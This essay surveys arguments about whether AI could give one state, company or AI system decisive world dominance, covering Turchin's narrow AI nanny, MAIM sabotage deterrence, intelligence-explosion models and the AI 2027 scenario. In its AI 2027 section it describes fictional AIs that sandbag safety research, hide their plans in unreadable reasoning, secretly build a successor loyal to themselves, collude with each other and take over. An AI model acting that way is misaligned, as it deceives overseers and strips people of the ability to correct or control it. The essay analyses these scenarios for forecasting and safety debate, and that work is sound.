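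Millidge adds that people could learn from mistakes in a world with many powers. If the first advanced AI turns out badly but can't take over, its developers can build the second one differently. With a singleton there may be only one attempt. Wu also thinks people would be safer among competing AIs, since some would block any attempt to exterminate humanity if it might strengthen a rival. This protection would last only as long as human survival helped those AIs compete.

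The choice also affects how people should prepare. Strong computer security and close competition both make it harder for a hostile AI to take over, but Millidge notes that they also stop a well-intentioned AI from disarming a dangerous rival. Preventing any one party from dominating also takes some power, as Drexler's plan for defence did. A treaty strong enough to stop any company or country from getting too far ahead would itself count as a singleton.

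## A state that seeks dominance with specialised AI

In Bostrom's scenario, the leader can dominate the world because only it has a superintelligence. A government might achieve dominance with specialised systems that are neither superintelligent nor general. *Narrow AI Nanny* (Turchin, 2018) describes how a nuclear power could combine such systems for intelligence gathering, planning and manufacturing to gain a decisive lead, then use surveillance to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. The proposal is therefore relevant to whether narrow AI could produce a single dominant power, and it does not depend on narrow systems producing runaway growth in capability.

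### A nanny without superintelligence

Turchin assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe. This is a reason not to build AGI at all, because engineers should not build an explosive system that they can neither prove safe nor test in stages. But no world authority can watch every laboratory, and he thinks rivalry between the United States and China makes a joint halt unlikely. He also sees a reason to build AGI, because people may need powerful AI to prevent other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics.

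He sees three ways to resolve this contradiction. The AI could be an extension of a person, with no aims of its own. It could be a copy of a human mind. Or it could lack general intelligence and get its power from its owner's data and resources, which is the option he develops.

The "nanny" comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who asked in 2012 whether humanity should build a global AI Nanny to delay the singularity until people understood it better. Turchin objects that Goertzel's nanny would itself be superintelligent, so its builders would immediately face the control problem they were trying to postpone. He proposes instead what he calls AI police, a worldwide surveillance system that uses narrow AI to interpret the data. It would find every laboratory capable of forbidden research and monitor it for early signs of trouble. Intelligence agencies already do similar work, but the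 AI police would have no gaps in coverage.

### Where the lead would come from

A planning system might treat a confrontation between nuclear powers as a game and look for a winning sequence of moves, as AlphaGo Zero does in Go. Turchin calls this the most straightforward route but an unlikely one, because it needs a nearly perfect model of a chaotic world. The system also could not practise on repeated real wars the way AlphaGo Zero practised on 29 million games.

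His other routes require less capable software. Intelligence systems could uncover an opponent's secrets while protecting their owner's. Better engineering software could make military equipment cheaper and more plentiful. Some systems could aim propaganda at particular audiences, and others could help the members of a large organisation think together, for example by pooling their forecasts. The owner might not have to fight, since a convincing demonstration could persuade a rival to accept inspections.

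Turchin thinks a state would have to combine several of these systems, and that only the United States and China had the resources to do it. He expects the work to happen inside an intelligence agency. The US National Security Agency had about 40,000 employees, a budget of around $10 billion, and data that no company could collect. Such an agency could also read everything outside researchers published while publishing nothing itself. Kokotajlo later used this asymmetry in his own argument for a single winner.

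This part of the proposal is out of date. In 2018 narrow AI was advancing while AGI lagged, but companies have since built the leading systems, which are general-purpose. A government that tried the plan today would probably take a general model and specialise it. It would still not need a superintelligence, so the proposal's main idea holds.

### Mennen's conditions and Sotala's distinction

Turchin builds on earlier writers who asked whether an AI could take over the world without first improving itself. Alex Mennen suggested in 2017 that this could happen if the AI was better at taking over the world than at programming AIs. It could also happen if the AI could build a more capable successor but chose not to, because it could not be sure the successor would share its goals.

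Mennen expected such an AI to have a smaller advantage than one that had gone through an intelligence explosion. People would therefore have a better chance of confining it, and a takeover attempt would be more likely to fail. People could also monitor its goals more easily. Turchin's conditions also require the AI to outdo other AIs and other states, as well as the people around it. Turchin thinks a small advantage probably leads to a multipolar outcome.

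Mennen was writing about an AI that acts for itself. In the nanny proposal, a government owns the systems and decides whether to improve them, so an AI's doubts about its successor hardly matter. The first condition still matters, and in Kaj Sotala's version it requires that in some area the AI's ability to attack exceed humanity's ability to defend. One area may be enough, so a narrow system could qualify.

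Sotala also distinguished a decisive strategic advantage from a *major strategic advantage*, which is much weaker but does not require superintelligence. Turchin admits that most of his routes lead only to a major advantage, although he writes of a decisive one throughout. This is a serious concession because, as he says, trying to use a smaller advantage is riskier and probably more violent.

### A lead of one year

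Turchin also concedes that the lead would be temporary and might last no more than a year, a figure he does not explain. A year could be enough if the leader disarmed everyone else in that time, because surveillance would then stop them from catching up. But the United States was the only nuclear power for four years, and in that time the Soviet Union did not surrender and built its own bomb.

The leader might not even know that it was ahead. In 1947, two years before its first nuclear test, the Soviet Union hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret, which left others unsure how far it had got. Uncertainty of this kind matters because a mistake would be so costly. Suppose a government expects to gain G from a successful takeover and to lose L in a failed one, which would probably mean a world war. If p is the chance that its lead is real, the attempt pays only when

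p·G > (1 − p)·L, which is the same as p > L/(G + L)

If failure would cost nine times what success would bring, the government has to be more than 90 per cent sure.

Turchin proposes that a state get ahead in surveillance first and use it to measure its rivals' other capabilities. This would work better for factories and armies, which are hard to hide, than for secret software, because an agency that finds no such software can't tell whether any exists. If neither side can be sure of the other's strength, he expects both to hold back. Two watchful powers might then police the world between them, though less effectively than a single power would, since each would still be tempted to race for superintelligence.

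### The codebreakers and other precedents

Turchin's best historical example is the bombe, the electromechanical machine that Alan Turing designed to help break Germany's Enigma cipher. It did one job and gave the Allies an enormous advantage in information. Its makers had a less certain lead than Turchin supposes. He thinks they probably knew they were ahead, because Germany did not switch to harder codes, but the German navy added a fourth wheel to its Enigma machines in 1942, and the British could not read most U-boat messages for much of that year. Meanwhile, German codebreakers were reading the cipher that protected Allied convoys. Even when the Allies could read German messages, their armies still had to fight until 1945.

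His second example is Stuxnet, a program that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme. He cites it as a case of disarming an enemy, but it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Stuxnet also did not learn, so it is weak evidence about AI.

The third precedent is Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data in the 2016 American election. Turchin suggests that an AI takeover of the world had "in some sense" already happened there. This greatly overstates the case, since nobody has shown that the company changed the result. His precedents show that a narrow system can matter a great deal in a conflict, but none of them gave its owner control of a rival country.

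### Living under the AI police

Turchin presents the plan as what a hypothetical rational agent would do, not as a recommendation, and writes that there is "nothing good" about it. He would prefer a United Nations committee to prevent global risks. He thinks countries might create one if they saw a small but obvious danger, such as an approaching asteroid, though the committee would still need AI police to monitor research.

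He writes that the winner of a successful takeover could become a totalitarian world government, that its opponents might turn to terrorism, and that officials could use the system to enrich themselves. He also expects that a state that seized the world would do so for nationalist or sectarian reasons and would continue to underestimate the dangers of AI. It might fail to foresee new threats if it banned advanced AI, but it would face the control problem again if it built advanced AI for its own use.

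Narrow AI systems would have no ambitions of their own, but an ambitious ruler could still use them to seek dominance. Turchin notes that totalitarian states dominated information long before computers, and gives the example of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. The Stasi needed tens of thousands of officers and even more informers, who failed to save the regime in 1989. Replacing such people with software would remove the risk that they lose faith in the government or abandon their work. That makes lasting control more plausible than it was in the twentieth century, provided someone can gain control in the first place.

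### Rivals who would not wait

Other states might intervene before the leader's year is up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any serious bid for dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other.

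A state that sees a rival about to build a vastly superior AI has reason to stop it, because the rival could use the AI to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threatened state also has the means. It could start with spying and covert interference and go as far as openly attacking data centres, which are large and hard to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A state that understood that its rivals could and would want to stop it would not try to build such an AI.

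Hendrycks and colleagues use this argument against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which they report a congressional commission had suggested. The site would be easy to spot by satellite, and many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They do not expect China to wait for the result. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the abilities it would forbid.

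Like Sotala, they distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower its opponents in most conflicts but leave nuclear deterrence in place, while a "strategic monopoly" would remove that deterrence too. They think the most likely route to a monopoly is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research without people. Their example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that each work 100 times as fast as a human. Even if the whole field moved only ten times as fast, it would make a decade of progress in a year.

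The threat of sabotage is a better answer to this kind of race than to the nanny proposal. An intelligence agency that improved its codebreaking and planning software would never start recursive self-improvement, and its computers would look much the same as before. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human abilities across all strategically important domains. This definition requires less than Bostrom's, and a large integrated system of specialised military AIs might meet it even if it lacked abilities with no strategic use, such as writing good poetry.

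### Seeing a bid in time

The MIRI essay, whose author, David Abecassis, does not speak for the whole institute, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. The rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the line.
3. It can explain clearly where the line is.
4. It is able to carry out its threat.
5. It is willing to do so.
6. The threat would cost the rival more than the rival could gain.
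7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

The threat of sabotage may not stop a state from pursuing dominance through AI, because its rivals could struggle to find the project or judge its capabilities. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a launch is unmistakable. A government might hide an AI project or spread it over many sites. Even if it worked in the open, foreign observers might misjudge what the system could do. The MIRI essay adds that a model can gain abilities after training through the software around it, known as its harness. For example, a spy who knew everything about GPT-6 Astra except its harness could have badly misjudged its ARC-AGI-3 score.

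Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. They suggest that an AI could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied with an agreement. The MIRI essay calls this circular because states need inspections to know when to carry out the threat, but rivals won't accept inspections unless the threat is already believable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that spies can already learn a good deal because security at most laboratories is lax, but this answers the objection only while security stays that way.

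Where to draw the red line is just as contentious. Hendrycks proposes drawing it at fully automated AI research, but a developer can approach that point in small steps. Anthropic has already automated about a quarter of its research by its own measure, and no particular percentage marks the point at which a rival government must act. The MIRI essay also warns that a recursion might go too fast for rivals to identify it and respond.

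Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a laboratory can go from 60 to 70 per cent automation without anyone outside noticing, while a blackout is obvious to everyone.

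### Delay and escalation

A successful attack might achieve little. The MIRI essay points out that developers can return to a saved version of a model after sabotage. Its author has also watched tabletop exercises in which both sides sabotaged each other and neither was stopped. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a state that gives up its project loses the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged.

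Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. It makes a bid for dominance slower and more expensive, and can push a rival towards less dangerous methods. The value of the delay depends on who is slowed. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and sabotage cuts its speed by a quarter. A follower working at full speed would catch up in two years. But if the leader retaliates and both slow by a quarter, the leader stays ahead, and the follower needs eight months instead of six to reach the leader's current position.

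Retaliation could also go much further. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear response. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND objects that peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to do so. He again warns, as he did with Rehman and Mueller, of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

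Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for total dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They say the danger comes from the race, and that agreed steps of escalation would make a frightened government less likely to go straight to war. They are right that a rival would be frightened whatever the doctrine. But a doctrine of sabotage gives governments a reason to prepare attacks years in advance, and a state that discovers those preparations may not see them as defensive.

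Mazarr would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and avoid falling far behind. Above all, he wants them to make themselves less vulnerable by dispersing, hiding and defending their AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over either winning the race or restricting it. This advice contradicts MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable and treats a heavily protected one as a possible sign of a bid for dominance.

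The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly AI will advance. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no country would face a sudden defeat. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. By the earlier formula, if capability doubles every year, that gap makes the leader only 1.4 times as capable, which is probably too small a lead to justify a war. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. In that case, resilience would protect the leader's project along with everyone else's, and sabotage might be the followers' last chance to stop it.

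### What governments have declared

In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it American policy to maintain and strengthen the country's dominance in AI. In late July, the United States published a plan that described a race it had to win, and China published one that called for international cooperation on governing AI. In documents like these, dominance mostly means having the leading industry and the economic and military benefits that come with it. This goal falls far short of disarming every rival, but that may not reassure foreign defence ministries.

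China's preference for cooperation may be self-interested. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down. NIPP also criticises both governments' statements for treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and limit. In its view, the real competition is over chips, factories and talent. If so, a country could gain a large advantage without appearing to seek dominance.

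Mazarr finds little sign that either government expects a sudden, decisive moment. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and most reports suggest Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. But public statements are weak evidence about the kind of programme Turchin describes, because a government serious about it would keep it secret.

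## The AI 2027 scenario: one company automates AI research

A company could get far ahead without any government planning it, if its AI systems made its research much faster than its rivals'. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story of this kind, told month by month from 2025 to 2030. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who had already argued that a single winner does not require a sudden jump. In one of the story's two endings, AI systems take over the world, and in the other, a small committee controls the AI.

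The AI 2027 scenario is relevant to both the capability claim and the claim about a single power. Its AI systems are broad from the start, so it doesn't test whether narrow systems would be enough, but the runaway growth begins with one strong speciality.

The authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then scrapped the draft and did it again. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. A story this detailed is unlikely to come true as a whole, even if every step is reasonable. Eli Lifland, a co-author and competitive forecaster, accepts this in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026). He says vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones are worth working through. In April 2025 the authors thought the year in the title was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median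 forecasts were somewhat later.

### How OpenBrain pulls ahead

The leading company in *AI 2027* is a fictional one called OpenBrain. In late 2025 its rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain focuses on AI that is good at AI research, so that each model helps build the next before anyone catches up. Agent-1, the first of these models, knows more facts than any person and solves well-specified programming problems very quickly, but it is bad at long, simple tasks, such as finishing a video game it has not played before. Good's argument requires only skill at designing machines, so an uneven system like this is enough for it.

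Kokotajlo and colleagues use a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up the company's research. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company learns as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which they assume account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate. With a multiplier of 10, total progress is therefore about (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 times as fast as normal.

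| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | Multiplier | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Several match OpenBrain's previous model |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | China has just stolen Agent-2 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 | American rivals are about six months behind |
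| August 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 25 | China is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | China is still two months behind |

Agent-3 improves through much the same loop as AlphaGo Zero. OpenBrain lets the model think for a long time, or runs many copies at once, and keeps the best answers. It then trains a new model to give answers of that quality straight away, and repeats the process with the new model. The rules of Go determine who won, but work such as a research report has no definite right answer, so the loop needs models that can judge it reliably. The scenario assumes that such models exist by early 2027, and much of what happens afterward depends on that assumption.

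Agent-3 also reasons in a form that people can't read. Today's models mostly reason in text, and a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6). Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers back to itself, which may carry more than a thousand times as much information. This makes Agent-3 more capable and later helps Agent-4 hide its plans. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the first AIs to automate research may still think in plain English, in which case they would expect a better outcome.

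In AI 2027, research speed grows much more slowly than the AI workforce. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times, equivalent to 1.5 million at normal speed. Research goes only four times as fast, because experiments still take time and extra programming helps less and less. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed, so a year passes for them every week, but they also spend much of that time waiting for computers.

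OpenBrain stays ahead partly by keeping its best models to itself. It sells Agent-1 and later a cheaper version of Agent-3, but never Agent-2 or the full Agent-3. By August 2027 it also uses 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, while the Chinese government has merged its companies' research into one project with 10 per cent. Spies help China narrow the gap until the White House has OpenBrain's employees wiretapped and catches the last spy.

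China's lag falls from six months in mid-2026 to two months in August 2027, but it grows when measured in progress on algorithms. The six-month lag, with research at 1.5 times normal speed, equals nine months of ordinary research. The two-month lag, at 10 to 25 times normal speed, equals 20 to 50 months. As in Bostrom's argument about head starts, the same calendar gap represents more progress as research speeds up.

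Up to this point, the scenario depends on having a single leader. If three companies had reached Agent-3 in the same month, competition for customers would have pushed them to sell it, and none could have gained much by keeping it secret. From here on, the scenario also depends on a rival close enough to frighten the leader.

### A vote and two endings

In September 2027, Agent-3, which helps monitor Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their work on some safety research. Agent-4 seems to have been doing that work badly on purpose. Human researchers write a memo about this, which leaks to the press, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee with the company. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The evidence is circumstantial, and America could lose its lead by stopping because China is only two months behind.

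In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4 instead of obeying the company. Agent-5 gains power by giving officials excellent advice until they let it run almost everything. Kokotajlo and colleagues claim that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That is hard to believe, since companies have long employed such lobbyists without taking over a government. Agent-5 would need its other advantages, such as its access to everyone's messages and its usefulness in an arms race.

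By 2028, China also has a superhuman AI that pursues its own goals. The two AIs persuade their governments to replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Officials believe it will serve both countries, but it carries out a bargain between the two AIs. Consensus-1 has no rival, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

This single power comes from a merger, as Good guessed in 1962 when he suggested that an American and a Russian machine would join up. Here the AIs merge to avoid a war with each other. They enforce the agreement by having each country gradually replace its chips with new ones that can only run Consensus-1. If one side breaks the agreement when the work is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight that 30 per cent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's. The scheme works only if each AI can check what Consensus-1 will do,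 and Kokotajlo and colleagues say that nobody can build an AI to such a specification today.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the same committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. Engineers lock the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, so the copies can communicate only by sending messages in English. Researchers then question separate copies about their past work, and the copies tell contradictory lies, which is enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The copies had acted as one largely because they shared a memory. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves through messages without a shared memory, so locking it might not be enough in practice.

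OpenBrain then trains a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, and by December China has caught up. The President restores OpenBrain's lead with the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry. He shuts down the AGI projects of the five leading American rivals and sells most of their computers to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, which is five times China's share and a larger lead than runaway research alone had produced.

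Control passes to an enlarged committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Some members think about seizing power by giving the AIs secret loyalties, but they hold back, partly because they don't trust their allies and partly because the AIs' reasoning is readable and would expose the plot. To stop members from plotting with an AI's help, the committee lets all of them read one another's conversations with it.

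Rivals keep some power for longer in this ending. China's AI is weaker than America's but strong enough to bargain, so it betrays the Chinese government in return for a minority share of the resources in space. By 2030 most countries are joining a world government that uses the United Nations' name but is under American control. That government would count as a singleton, but it results from a forced merger, a treaty and a coup in China, all of which other people might have prevented.

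Kokotajlo's group recommends neither ending. In its later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify the ban, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of making it safe and spreading its power widely. Thomas Larsen, another co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

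### When automated research speeds up

The multipliers in the AI 2027 scenario are guesses. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, look for a general condition under which AI research done by AIs would keep accelerating even if nobody built another chip.

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest improvements have been made by then, so the next doubling takes more work. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort so far doubles.

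One doubling of efficiency then requires the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers share that work. If their efforts add up without loss, the time for each doubling is the time for the last one multiplied by

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Research speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes three months:

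| r | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long as the last | 74 months |
| 1 | the same time | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 10 months |

At r = 1.2 the tenth doubling takes about a month, and at r = 0.8 it takes more than 14 months. A fairly small error in r could therefore lead to a forecast of runaway progress instead of a long slowdown, or the reverse. Even at r = 0.8, though, the ten doublings would amount to a thousandfold gain in about six years, which would be enormous.

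Eth and Davidson looked at how much past research effort had improved algorithms, and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. That makes an r above 1 plausible, but the evidence comes from human researchers. A follow-up by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, relies heavily on the same earlier estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation. Unlike the simple formula, it includes the jump in speed when AI first takes over the research, the losses when many researchers work side by side, and the distance to the limits of what software can do. Those limits mean r can't stay above 1 forever.

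Limited computing power could also slow the process. Training a new model from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for training and experiments, so both could speed up along with the rest of the process. A training run that takes three months would take six weeks after one doubling of efficiency.

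But the company can use that gain to train either the same model in half the time or a better one in the same time, and developers have often preferred the better model. OpenBrain avoids this trade-off for a while by giving up large new training runs and continually updating the model it has. In June 2027 it still spends 25 per cent of its computing power on experiments, and only 6 per cent on the 250,000 copies of Agent-3 that write and run the code. More copies would not help much if experiments were already limiting progress.

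### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A lead in software does not by itself give anyone more factories or food. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson examines whether the country that leads in AI could eventually use its lead to produce almost everything, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone.

As with rival AI projects, the larger economy pulls further ahead only if growth speeds up. Davidson expects this to happen once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, because a country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. (He notes that most economists don't expect this.) His simple model of such an economy is

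Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant. A larger economy grows faster at every moment. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output, another with 40 per cent, and they neither trade nor copy each other. Halfway to the date at which the formula gives the larger bloc infinite output, its share is 67 per cent. When 94 per cent of the time has passed, it is 90 per cent.

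The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. America's share can't rise eightfold from a quarter, but if the ratio of its output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, its share would be about 73 per cent, close to Davidson's own figure of about 70. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, and presents American dominance in the technology as the administration's goal.

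No country is self-sufficient, so suddenly ending trade would be very expensive. America would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could make more chips. Davidson replies that if every country's output fell by two thirds, the leader would still have the same share. If its economy was doubling every few months, it would soon recover, though voters would be hard to persuade in the meantime.

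Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on methods from American companies, and a rival can take apart any robot it can buy. If an American AI teaches workers in a German factory to make better robots, American firms earn money, but the robots and the factory are in Germany. To prevent such copying, the US government would have to block profitable sales by American companies, against the wishes of many Americans. Davidson thinks this would take a very well-coordinated effort, perhaps by a group that had seized power, or by America and its allies acting against authoritarian countries. America and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

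A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks would stop once AIs did all the research, because no human would know the important secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or possibly months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. That condition is doubtful, and the July attack suggests that a workforce of AIs may not stay where its owner puts it.

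Davidson also considers whether a single company could do it. After gaining a monopoly on advanced AI, the company would need more physical capital than everyone else combined, and the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company began with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival caught up, its factories and robots would have to double every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. Davidson first estimated a doubling time of about a year, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later wrote that the AI available after a software explosion might allow much faster doubling. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, but cars can't build car factories.

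A country's lead in technology would end when others caught up, but a lead in resources might last. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output might claim 90 per cent of the solar system's resources and keep them after losing its technical advantage. Davidson doesn't say how the country would defend its claim against others that had caught up.

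### Thorstad's case against a singularity

Thorstad doubts that AI will become many times more intelligent than any person within years or months. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which Riley Harris summarises for the Effective Altruism Forum, he puts the burden of proof on those who expect this.

He begins with the tendency of research to get harder. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers doubled the capacity of their chips about every two years, but only by spending far more on research, whose productivity fell eighteen-fold. By Eth and Davidson's test, this is weaker evidence against a runaway than it looks. Capacity doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose about eighteen-fold, which is just over four doublings. If total effort grew in about the same proportion, r was roughly 5. Research can therefore get harder every year while r stays well above the threshold. However, chips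 are a poor guide to software, and making better chips takes new factories as well as better ideas.

Thorstad also points out that intelligence has not kept pace with hardware. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and some other tasks. Whether linear gains are disappointing depends on the scale used to measure them. On the Elo scale for chess and Go, every extra 200 points multiplies the odds of winning by about three, so linear gains in rating mean exponential growth in the odds.

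Another of his reasons is that one slow component can hold back all the others. A commenter on Harris's summary replies that AI developers can often work around a shortage. If they lack data, they can use more computing power to generate it or find algorithms that need less of it. This works for data up to a point, but it works less well when the slow component is a physical process, such as a clinical trial or the construction of a power station.

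Thorstad then disputes Chalmers's argument for runaway growth in intelligence. Chalmers had suggested that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat more able than most people and could design a computer when most could not have designed anything like it. Thorstad objects that runaway growth needs large returns at every step, and the example shows a large return at only one moment in history. He adds that designing machines is a different ability from general intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably cleverer and did not invent the computer.

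Thorstad's objection to Bostrom is more damaging. Bostrom's 18-month example assumed constant design effort, but that effort had been growing enormously, so the history of hardware gives no reason to expect resistance to improvement to fall as machines get better.

Some commenters reply that standard models of economic growth predict acceleration even with strong diminishing returns, if AI can do most jobs and money can buy more AI workers. One defender of Thorstad's paper answers that this concerns the economy, not machine intelligence, and that fast growth is not the same as accelerating growth. An economy that grows by 10 per cent every year is growing fast, but at a constant rate. The distinction is correct but does not refute the models, which predict a rising growth rate if their assumptions hold.

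Thorstad is right that the older arguments took the returns on research for granted. Eth and Davidson try to measure them, which is the kind of evidence he asks for. Their result would be stronger if it came from AI systems already doing research by themselves.

### AI as an ordinary technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to change the economy as much as electricity did, but over decades. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to adopt it are separate stages, and each has its own limits on how fast it can go. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and work around them, which took a generation or more. A hospital can't responsibly use a new system until someone has established that it is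 safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people should worry about an AI system's power, meaning its ability to change the world, rather than its intelligence. In their view, people can decide how much power to give an intelligent system.

Slow adoption doesn't stop OpenBrain from getting ahead, because its crucial research happens inside the company, before it sells the results. The essay's argument is stronger against the later part of the story, in which a lead becomes control. In late 2026 bureaucracy is still slowing the Pentagon's use of AI, but in 2028 generals are handing whole weapons programmes to Agent-5. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this change to fear of China, and governments do sometimes move quickly in an arms race. It would still be a remarkable change for a large organisation to make in about two years, and it would depend on people choosing to give up control.

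### How much research AI was doing in 2026

Several heads of AI companies believe that runaway AI self-improvement has begun. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman of OpenAI said in a podcast quoted by Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, and Elon Musk agreed. Both men sell AI, and investors were putting hundreds of millions of dollars into new companies that promised self-improving systems. Axios adds that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers.

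Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for its own automated research in August 2026 allows a rough comparison with the story. If automated work takes no time and people do the rest at their old speed, one task after another, a multiplier of m requires AI to do a share of 1 − 1/m of the work:

| Multiplier | Share of the work AI must do | When OpenBrain reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | Early 2026 |
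| 3 | 67% | January 2027 |
| 10 | 90% | June 2027 |
| 50 | 98% | September 2027 |

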